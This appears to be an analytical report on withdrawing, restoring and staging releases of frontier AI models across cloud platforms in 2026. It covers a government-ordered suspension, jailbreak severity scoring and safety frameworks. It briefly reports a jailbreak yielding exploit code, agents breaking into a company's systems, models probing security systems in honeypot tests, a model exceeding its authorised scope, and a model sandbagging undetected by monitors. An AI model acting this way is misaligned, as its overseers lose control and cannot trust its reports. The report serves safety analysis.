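O'Brien, Ee and Williams had considered this kind of emergency almost three years earlier in *Deployment corrections* (2023), which asks what a developer should do if a released model turns out to be dangerous despite testing. They proposed a set of deployment corrections, which are changes to a model already in use, from limits on some users to complete withdrawal. Their plan for applying these corrections is based largely on how cybersecurity teams respond to attacks.

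### From one banned account to a full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of correction. The table's last column adds what each would require when another company offers the model.

| Correction | Examples | What it requires on a third-party platform |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban an account, or keep only approved customers | The company that holds the accounts has to act |
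| Limit the frequency of use | Cap the number of prompts per hour | The company that sets the quotas has to act |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can read, stop fine-tuning | Someone has to install the change on each platform |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, or stop the model from using outside tools | Someone has to know what customers have built |
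| Shut down | Remove the model from sale, cut power to its machines, or destroy it | Every company that runs a copy has to stop |

Developers can combine these corrections. In one hypothetical case, a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people start using the model to cause political instability and steal trade secrets. The developer restores the old limit but exempts approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. In another, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but decides that the attackers could break into their accounts, so it removes the model for everyone.

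In an emergency, a developer can fall back on limiting a model to approved customers only if it already has a list of them. Drawing up the list during the emergency takes time, and the developer may not know who its customers on a cloud platform are. Without a list, it may have to choose between leaving the model available to everyone and removing it completely.

### Planning before the emergency

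The plan has four steps: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the difficult decisions belong in preparation, when the developer decides what evidence would justify each correction, who can order it, and what customers will use instead.

O'Brien and colleagues show why staff need the authority to act, using the example of a model that starts giving irrelevant answers at 1 a.m. When customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, software automatically cuts off all but a few essential users. The security team works until 5 a.m. and concludes that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them. If the same model also runs on three clouds, someone at each one has to be awake and able to shut it down, unless the developer can switch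 off those copies itself.

During execution, the developer first contains the problem and then fixes its cause. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, closing the account contains the problem unless the user has already circulated the design. Either way, the developer needs to stop other users from getting the same help, which may take much longer. Recovery includes testing the repaired model, ideally with outsiders, and working out why the original checks missed the fault.

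Contracts can make it easier or harder to correct or withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend terms that explicitly allow the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If a contract promises minimum uptime, it should make an exception for emergencies, or the developer will be under pressure to restore a dangerous model. They also want developers to settle the cost of refunds before release, so that it doesn't deter them from acting.

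O'Brien and colleagues say that developers should require partners who hold a model's weights to carry out corrections when asked. They also recommend that developers and computing providers share a plan listing what each company can see, what it can change and when it must inform the others. This advice is very relevant to Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs Claude in an account that Anthropic can't enter.

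### Anthropic withdraws Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. AWS and GitHub offered it the same day, and so did Google, as Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Anthropic's chief executive, and that the company would need a licence to export the models or transfer them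 within the country.

The order still allowed Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A cloud provider would probably have had the same problem, since it may know that a customer is an American company without knowing the nationality of the employee typing the prompt.

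The suspension reached other companies' platforms within hours. GitHub added a note dated 12 June to its launch notice, saying that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot and that other Claude models still worked. AWS told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's copy of the AWS notice, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), is timestamped 1:26 a.m. on 13 June with no time zone, so AWS posted the notice about four hours after the order if the time is UTC, or about eight if it is Eastern. AWS may have cut off access somewhat before or after it posted the notice.

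Google recorded much less. Google Cloud's release notes, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), list the launch but not the suspension or the return, even in a copy from mid-August. Google also left its launch announcement uncorrected for at least some weeks. Customers who relied on either page could have thought Fable 5 was available throughout June, although those who tried to use it would have quickly found that it wasn't.

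### The uneven return

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic restored it for them while negotiating about the rest. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this kind of approved list, which was much easier to apply to a few known organisations than to Fable 5's users.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to the company's own apps and API the next day and to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms the return on 1 July. The suspension lasted between 18 and 19 days, longer than the two weeks given in that headline.

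Fable 5 was at least partly working on Bedrock by 2:50 a.m. Eastern Time on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that an engineer in Japan got an answer from the model through a profile that routes requests among AWS's US data centres. A global profile returned errors three times in a row from one region and a different error, about data retention, from another. Mantle, a newer way of calling Bedrock's models, returned an error indicating that Fable 5 did not exist.

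Mantle was serving the model by about 5 July, according to Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*. The first call still failed because Mantle had its own data retention setting. The customer had agreed in June to share data with Anthropic, but had to agree again for Mantle. Classmethod had not tried Mantle before the suspension, so the suspension may not have caused the delay.

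GitHub announced on 1 July that it had re-enabled Fable 5 in Copilot (post reproduced in traeai, 2026). Box, a document management company, lists the same day as the release date for Fable 5 on AWS in its product. Google was apparently slower. In a forum post about Claude Sonnet 5, which reached its platform on 30 June, Google Cloud told developers that Fable 5 would return soon.

| Where customers used Fable 5 | When access ended | When access returned |
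|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps and API | Evening of 12 June | 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS notice stamped 1:26 a.m. on 13 June, time zone unknown | 1 July through one route; through Mantle by about 5 July |
| Google Cloud | No date announced in its release notes | Soon after 30 June; no date in its release notes |
| Microsoft Foundry | Exact time unclear | Soon after 30 June; exact date unclear |

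A customer with a choice of platforms could therefore get Fable 5 back days earlier on one than on another. This uneven timing was mostly an inconvenience, but it could be dangerous when a model returns with a repaired safeguard, because a platform might restore the model before installing the repair. Anthropic says it added a new safety classifier before Fable 5 returned. Customers would need to test each platform to confirm that the classifier was running there.

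### How serious was the jailbreak?

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon sells access to Fable 5 through AWS, so it had a commercial reason to keep the model available, but its researchers' work suggests that companies hosting a model can still be useful critics of it.

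Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor. In its tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker who wanted only that demonstration would have gained little from exploiting the weakness in Fable 5.

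This is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the method behind them. If the method can get an easy task past a safeguard, it might also work for a harder task that weaker models can't do. Anthropic says the method exposed no capability unique to the Mythos models, but it doesn't describe testing the method on much harder targets, so outsiders have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

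The dispute is also about what Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to block. They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as what Anthropic calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. With a minor jailbreak, a user can get answers only to requests inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak lets them get help with a specific attack, and a universal one with a whole class of attacks. Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor.

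The government has said less in public. An administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos raised national security concerns. The official also said that the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, possibly within a few weeks.

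If that was the main reason, the government wanted time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't answer this concern, because a government worried about everything Fable 5 can do might see one jailbreak as a sign that others will follow. Anthropic itself expects people to find more jailbreaks and doubts that any developer can prevent all of them.

Outsiders can infer little from the order about how bad the jailbreak was, because the government's motives are unclear and may have been political. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on military use. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution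 about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising its models as dangerous.

### A 99% block rate and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This view of the old safeguards is surprising because the Commerce Department had restricted the models, but Anthropic does not give CAISI's results in detail.

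The 99% block rate applies only to one known method. Anthropic would need to measure the rate separately for unrelated jailbreaks and for variations that an attacker might invent after learning about the new classifier. It would also need to keep measuring, because attackers can change their approach after each update.

Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks, but even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests use the forbidden method, and the classifier blocks 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It would then block 99 real attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests. A developer might accept that for a very dangerous jailbreak, but probably not for one whose results people can get from a small public model.

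### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and its partners would have had an easier argument if they and the government had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed to score each one on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools;
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks it helps with;
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack;
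- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else can find or obtain it.

Suppose an expert finds a prompt that makes a model write working attacks on one brand of home router, which no weaker model can do. The prompt works about once in 40 attempts, and she tells only the developer. A month later, somebody else publishes an improved version that works the first time. The scores might be:

| Criterion | When the expert reports it | After somebody publishes it |
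|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High |
| Breadth | Low | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | High |
| Discoverability | Low | High |

The model is the same in both columns, but many more people can now attack the routers, so the developer has to keep revising the score. The score would fall again if a free model could write the same attacks, because the jailbreak would then give attackers little they didn't already have.

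Anthropic's proposal does not explain how to combine the four scores. A simple average would be a poor choice because a well-known, effortless jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could score at least as high as the expert's secret one. It would be better to look at capability gain first and treat a jailbreak as minor if that score is very low, whatever its other scores are.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon discovered would score low on capability gain, and probably on breadth too, since Anthropic calls it narrow. The companies have not published enough to score it on the other two criteria, and publishing more could help attackers. A shared scale might have settled part of the argument with the government. But the official told Axios that how well prepared the government's own defenders are was a reason for the lockdown, and the scale has no criterion for that.

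Anthropic intended the scores to determine how quickly companies respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also planned to have a team monitor the main reporting channels around the clock and to let researchers submit jailbreaks through a programme on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable when a change could disrupt many customers, but attackers may be using the jailbreak while the report is being checked.

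Anthropic described the scale as a work in progress. It would be especially useful for a model on several clouds. Without it, AWS might consider a jailbreak minor while Google considered it severe, and one cloud's customers could lose access or get a new safeguard days before the other's.

### Switching off is the easy part

Anthropic and its partners withdrew Fable 5 much faster than Anthropic had corrected the misdirected requests in 2025, when it took two weeks to finish deploying the fix on Bedrock. But a shutdown is much simpler, because each company only has to stop answering requests for one model. A correction also requires finding the cause of the fault, building a repair and checking that it works.

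The order also removed most reasons to hesitate. Anthropic had to obey or face penalties, and it could show the order to its partners. If Anthropic had only suspected a dangerous fault and asked the cloud platforms to withdraw the model as a precaution, AWS might reasonably have asked for evidence before cutting off paying customers, and Anthropic's own managers might have argued about it for days. The Fable 5 case does not show how long those discussions would have taken.

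This case also doesn't show whether Anthropic's monitoring would have found the jailbreak. Researchers found it, and a legal order then forced the withdrawal. Neither of Anthropic's two statements gives the time it first saw Amazon's report, so the few hours between the order and the shutdown may be only part of the reaction time.

Companies could learn more by running a drill in which they put a harmless test model on every platform, report an invented fault through the normal channels and measure how long the last copy takes to stop responding. The drill should include less obvious routes such as Mantle, because an attacker needs only one that still works. It should also include restoring the model with a new classifier, since that seems to have been harder to co-ordinate in June.

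O'Brien and colleagues suggest borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. Amazon already uses a version in customer service, where support staff can withdraw a product after complaints about defects. An AI developer and its cloud partners could agree that any of them may suspend a model on its own platform for a few hours while the others investigate. One company could then act quickly without convincing everyone first. But an overly cautious partner might suspend models too often, and attackers could move to a platform that was still serving the model.

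### What withdrawal costs customers

Withdrawing Fable 5 after three days was disruptive, but few customers could have come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days. They worry that companies will be less willing to act once customers have built important products around a model. Losing Fable 5 in June would have been much harder for a hospital that had spent six months adapting its software to the model than for a programmer who had tried it twice.

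Anthropic had more than customers' convenience to consider. Kahn reports that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing earlier that month and that the order could make investors less enthusiastic. Anthropic also objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Very few of those people can have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, but the number roughly indicates how many might later.

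Customers kept their other Claude models, which reduced the damage. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft made Claude generally available in Foundry on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended. Opus 4.8 was probably a good enough replacement for answering a question in a chat app, but it may have been a poor one for customers who had chosen Fable 5 to work for long periods without supervision. If a model disappears halfway through such a task, its replacement has to reconstruct the state of the unfinished work before continuing, and may make mistakes that the original would not have made.

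Ordinary outages show how fallback works on a smaller scale. On 16 July, Copilot users had trouble with Fable 5 for about four and a half hours, and at the worst point almost 31% of requests failed. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) attributes the problem to an upstream provider and notes that users could avoid it by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose. An individual user can switch in a few seconds, but a company that has built Fable 5 into its own product has to write and test the switch beforehand.

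O'Brien and colleagues want customers in high-stakes work to agree in advance on a replacement, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a person. In an emergency, the developer would contact these customers first and might let some of them keep the model while withdrawing it from everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a fallback is not always good enough. If a failure would be catastrophic, as in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start.

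An earlier model also has to be free of the fault that caused the withdrawal. If it was trained in much the same way, it may share the fault, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who can't rule this out remove earlier versions too. Customers who had planned only to switch to the previous Claude model would then need a second plan, perhaps with another company's model.

Good fallbacks also let a developer act on weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that a suspected fault would do $100 million of damage a day if real, and that a shutdown would prevent all of it but cost customers $10 million a day. The shutdown is worth the cost if the fault is at least 10% likely to be real. If fallbacks reduce the cost to $2 million a day, a 2% chance is enough.

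A fallback that helps customers can hurt the developer by sending them to a competitor. On a platform that offers GPT, Gemini and Claude, a customer can replace a suspended model without signing a new contract, and may not come back. A cautious developer could lose business to one that ignores the same risk. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share some of these losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do, with rules to stop companies from benefiting without paying their share.

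Some protections against outages can also make a withdrawal harder. After another provider problem on 29 July, when up to 21% of Fable 5 requests in Copilot failed, GitHub said it was adding more endpoints so that it would not depend on a single one (*Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers*, 2026). Copilot should send requests to another working copy of Fable 5 during an outage, but must not do so during a safety withdrawal. Software can't distinguish the two from failed requests alone, so GitHub would need a separate signal to make every endpoint stop serving the model.

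## How do developers choose between release everywhere and release in stages?

A developer can hold a model back much more easily before release than after it, because nobody depends on the model yet. In 2026, the large developers did this in two main ways. They either gave a few organisations access before everyone else, or released a guarded version to the public and a less restricted version of the same model to approved users.

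### What developers held back in 2026

The table compares the main releases. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol, and Argon, Carbon and Neon belong to Google's Gemini 4 family.

| Model | What the developer held back | For how long | Where customers could get it | What the developer reported learning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The whole model, from all but selected partners | No general release; a guarded successor came about two months later | Amazon Bedrock, for listed organisations | How partners could use it for defence |
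| GPT-5.6 Sol, late June | The whole model, during a limited preview | About two weeks, until 9 July | OpenAI's own services, at least | Ways to jailbreak it, which OpenAI credits to automated tests and not to the preview |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | The whole model at first, and advanced cyber functions for longer | Five days until general availability on Bedrock; no end date for the cyber functions | ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, Microsoft Foundry, Bedrock | Results of tests it ran before the first stage |
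| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | The whole model, from all but trusted cyber defenders | 13 days | Google's own services | Testers' views on the guardrails, without details |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Some cyber and biology functions, from unapproved users | No end date | Anthropic's services, AWS, Google Cloud, Foundry, GitHub Copilot | About 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1 |
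| Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November | A permissive cyber version, from unapproved users | No end date | Google Cloud | Nothing in the release notes |
| Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November | A permissive cyber version, from everyone for five days and then from unapproved users | No end date | Google Cloud | Nothing in the release notes |

Anthropic was the most restrictive with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including AWS, Google and Microsoft. The big clouds were therefore among the model's first users, and at least one of them also distributed it. WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor, counts more than 40 further organisations, and Anthropic later added about 150. On Bedrock, the model was available only to organisations on a list, in a single American region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) calls this a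 "deliberately cautious approach". WaveSpeedAI also quotes Anthropic as having no plan to release this model generally. Anthropic's aim was to make models of the same class safe enough for its users to deploy widely.

OpenAI moved much faster with Astra. According to its launch post, OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations on 3 September and promised to release it within days to ChatGPT's paying users and through its API, Azure and Bedrock. Microsoft opened it to customers in a limited access programme on the first day. AWS published *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) five days later.

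Five days may be enough to notice a fault that spoils many ordinary tasks, but it is too short to learn much about misuse, because a patient attacker could easily spend longer preparing. OpenAI had also announced the second stage on the day the first began, which made the second stage harder to stop.

Google kept its release plan for Argon more flexible. It announced the model without a public release date, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). It started with trusted defenders in its Fairwind Program and said it was still adjusting the guardrails using early testers' feedback, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). The defenders were to get a version without cyber guardrails, so useful feedback on guardrails that block too much presumably came from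 testers of the ordinary version. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Carbon and its permissive cyber version as generally available on the same day a month later, with no repeat of the earlier wait. The cyber version is "generally available" only to customers on the Fairwind list, so the label is a poor guide to how many people can use a model. The public version of Neon came out five days before the defenders' version, so defenders did not get a head start. They probably lost little, because they could already use the permissive version of Carbon.

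### Waiting, or splitting the model in two

Delaying wider access makes sense if the developer expects to be better prepared when the delay ends. By then, it might have stronger safeguards, or defenders might have fixed the flaws that the model can find. The safeguards don't have to withstand public use until the model is released to everyone.

Releasing two versions requires more confidence in the safeguards, because anyone can start attacking the guarded version immediately. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, a jailbreak that worked on every kind of cyber request would give an attacker much of what Mythos 5 can do without applying for access. Anthropic tells customers that Fable 5.2 has safeguards because people could misuse its capabilities for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons.

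The restricted version depends on a different safeguard, the developer's judgement of its users. Classifiers monitored approved partners' use of Mythos Preview but did not block it, according to a summary, also titled *Project Glasswing*, of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests and risks). That is sensible for a security team that needs working exploits, but it makes a partner's stolen credentials especially valuable to an attacker.

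OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives one measure of how strong the safeguards on a guarded version are. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made 30 similar attempts would still expect two or three to get past the model's own refusals. The release therefore depended heavily on the other layers, which include safety classifiers and a team that looks for abuse afterwards.

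OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so these accounts in effect get a third, stricter version of the model. This should work quite well on OpenAI's own services. On Bedrock, AWS holds the accounts, so one company would have to tell the other which customers look risky. OpenAI's post doesn't explain how that would work.

Developers can also release a model to everyone at once with strict safeguards, then loosen them in stages. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and planned to relax them later. Anthropic has done much the same with the Fable models. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security.

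Starting with a strict classifier and loosening it later suits a release on many platforms better than giving users access in stages, because a cloud that is slow to install the looser classifier keeps the stricter one for longer. But the developer learns mainly where the classifier was too strict, since attackers don't report their successes.

During training, Anthropic also limited Fable 5.2's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the low-level software that runs on AI chips. It says the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 in those skills. This limit is in the weights, so it applies on every cloud and presumably to Mythos 5.2 as well.

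Developers combine these methods. OpenAI delayed Astra by a few days for most users and limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with a larger programme, Daybreak Blue, to follow. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners in April and waited until June to release Fable 5 to the public, once it considered its safeguards good enough.

### What the companies' own rules require

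Developers publish frameworks that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm".

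Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each capability threshold with "Required Safeguards" meant to reduce risk to "acceptable levels". Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the new policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

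The passages that METR quotes from these three developers require safeguards to be good enough, but they don't require a staged release. Staging can still help a developer meet that requirement, since a risk that is unacceptable with ten million users may be acceptable with fifty carefully chosen ones. But a developer that is satisfied with its safeguards can release a model to everyone on the same day and still fully comply with its framework. Google said that releasing Argon's capabilities safely required a phased approach, which seems to have been a judgement about that one model.

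Those passages also don't mention other companies' platforms. OpenAI's rule is about deployment in general, so it presumably covers a release through Bedrock as much as one through ChatGPT. Amazon has its own framework, but the part METR quotes applies when "an Amazon frontier model" crosses a threshold. On that wording, assessing Claude and GPT is left to the companies that trained them. AWS may check those models in other ways before it sells them, but its framework doesn't seem to provide a second assessment of whether they are ready for release.

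Astra is the best example of a framework affecting a release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

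- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

In a post on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It began the release two days later.

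The framework therefore contributed to the delay. Nearly four weeks passed between the August announcement and the first release, compared with five days between the first release and general availability on Bedrock, so most of the caution came before any customer had the model. The framework's main weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and that OpenAI wrote the rule, ran most of the tests described in its post and decided whether it had passed.

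### What testers can find before release

In those weeks, OpenAI learned about hacking abilities in Astra that a developer would want to discover before its customers do. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it attacked a hardened browser and built a series of exploits that could run commands on a person's computer after the browser opened a single file.

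OpenAI also tested how Astra behaves without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that evaluation into honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI then simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

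Tests like these can end a release before its first public stage. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Because OpenAI found the problem before release, the public was not exposed to it and no cloud provider had to withdraw the model.

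Only weeks before the decision, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. A good result for one version is evidently weaker evidence about the next than one might hope, even when the update is small and the two versions have almost the same name.

Tests can miss problems, and some of these gaps may be getting worse. When OpenAI pushed Astra to deceive its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI stresses that this happened under adversarial conditions and that Astra generally breaks fewer safety rules than Sol. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. This seems to be one of the best reasons for keeping a public stage.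 Tests try to imitate customers' ordinary work, so a developer that watches that work closely has less need to guess whether the model is behaving differently because it suspects a test.

Outside testers make safety testing somewhat more independent. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models, and the US government was among the first testers of Astra's full cyber functions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also lets outside groups test early versions of its models, often with fewer guardrails, according to Stan Ventures' *OpenAI Brings Outside Experts Into Its Pre-Launch Safety Checks*. Testing these versions is a good way to find out what a model can do at worst, but not whether the public product is safe.

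The length of testing matters, but Help Net Security doesn't report it for Fable 5.2. Frequent releases limit the time available. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so giving testers a month with the finished model would have taken up more than two fifths of that time.

Even a month of testing can't replace real use, as a rough comparison shows. Suppose 20 experts each spend 80 hours on a new model, or 1,600 hours in total. If the public has 10 million ten-minute sessions a day, people will also have used the model for a total of 1,600 hours within a minute and a half of a full release. An expert's hour is far more useful for finding dangerous capabilities, because the expert knows what to try, but it may be no more useful than anyone else's for finding a rare fault in ordinary work.

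Pre-release testing can serve some of the purposes of a staged release by revealing what a model can do and catching some of its unwanted behavior. But it gives defenders time to patch their software only if they are among the testers, and it can't show how the model will behave once each cloud has added its own settings and customers have connected their own tools.

### Why same-day launch is tempting

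A developer that sells through several clouds has a reason to release on all of them at about the same time. If OpenAI's Astra had reached Azure a month before Bedrock, AWS would have had reason to complain, and some of its customers would have had reason to leave. Neither cloud's announcement mentions a promise of equal treatment, but OpenAI named both in its launch post and had the model on both within a week. Anthropic, which got almost half its revenue through the clouds in the first half of 2026, launched Fable 5.2 on all three large clouds at once.

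Rivals add to the pressure. OpenAI priced Astra the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) called Astra "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". Google then announced Argon at an introductory $2 and $10, and Anthropic cut its price to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2. The launches were also close together, with Astra coming two days after Fable 5.1 and Carbon one day after Fable 5.2. This looks like a race, but the dates alone can't show whether anyone hurried or the companies were simply ready at about the same time.

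A week's delay hurts a developer more when a competitor is about to launch something similar. Delay can also be expensive inside the company. OpenAI says the stricter security it applied to its research after the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Developers sometimes release in stages despite commercial pressure to move faster. Google had perhaps the strongest reason to rush in September, since it had abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro after promising it for June and had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It still kept Argon from the public for 13 days. OpenAI delayed Astra while Anthropic was selling Fable 5. These cases suggest that competition shortens stages more often than it eliminates them, but they are few, and nobody outside the companies knows how long the stages would have been without rivals.

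Restricted access also has commercial motives. OpenAI sees sales of its models for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, according to Fortune. It therefore earns money from the customers it judges trustworthy enough to use Astra's advanced functions. OpenAI has good reason to keep out criminals, since admitting one would badly damage its reputation, but a weaker reason to turn away a respectable customer with poor security.

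### The case for letting more people in

The best argument for wide release is that restricting a model to a few users limits how many organisations' problems it can fix. Wiz, a security company, used Argon in a free programme that scans critical public systems. According to Google, the model found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

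Mozilla reports that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws in its Firefox browser. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Developers chose which results to publish, so these are probably among the best. Even so, the results suggest that defenders without access are missing flaws that someone with a similar model could find.

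But a wide release of the guarded version gives these defenders limited help. Fable's classifiers block penetration testing and exploit-writing, which make up much of a security team's work. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks can slow or stop legitimate defensive work, and even long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A hospital's two-person IT team gets a better assistant for ordinary work on the first day, but it doesn't get the functions that Wiz used.

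For a small security team, how easily it can get approval for the restricted version matters more than whether the public release happens this week or next. Anthropic lets security teams apply for advanced cyber functions on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as on the Mythos models, so they need not pay for the most expensive model. If approval takes months, or in practice requires a large company's legal department, releasing two versions will keep small defenders waiting, just as a long stage would.

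## Who is responsible when several companies offer one model?

Developers' own frameworks hardly mention other companies' platforms, and the new laws on frontier models cover them in little more detail. The laws put most duties on the company that trained the model, but on some clouds that company may be the last to learn of misuse.

### An attack through a coding tool

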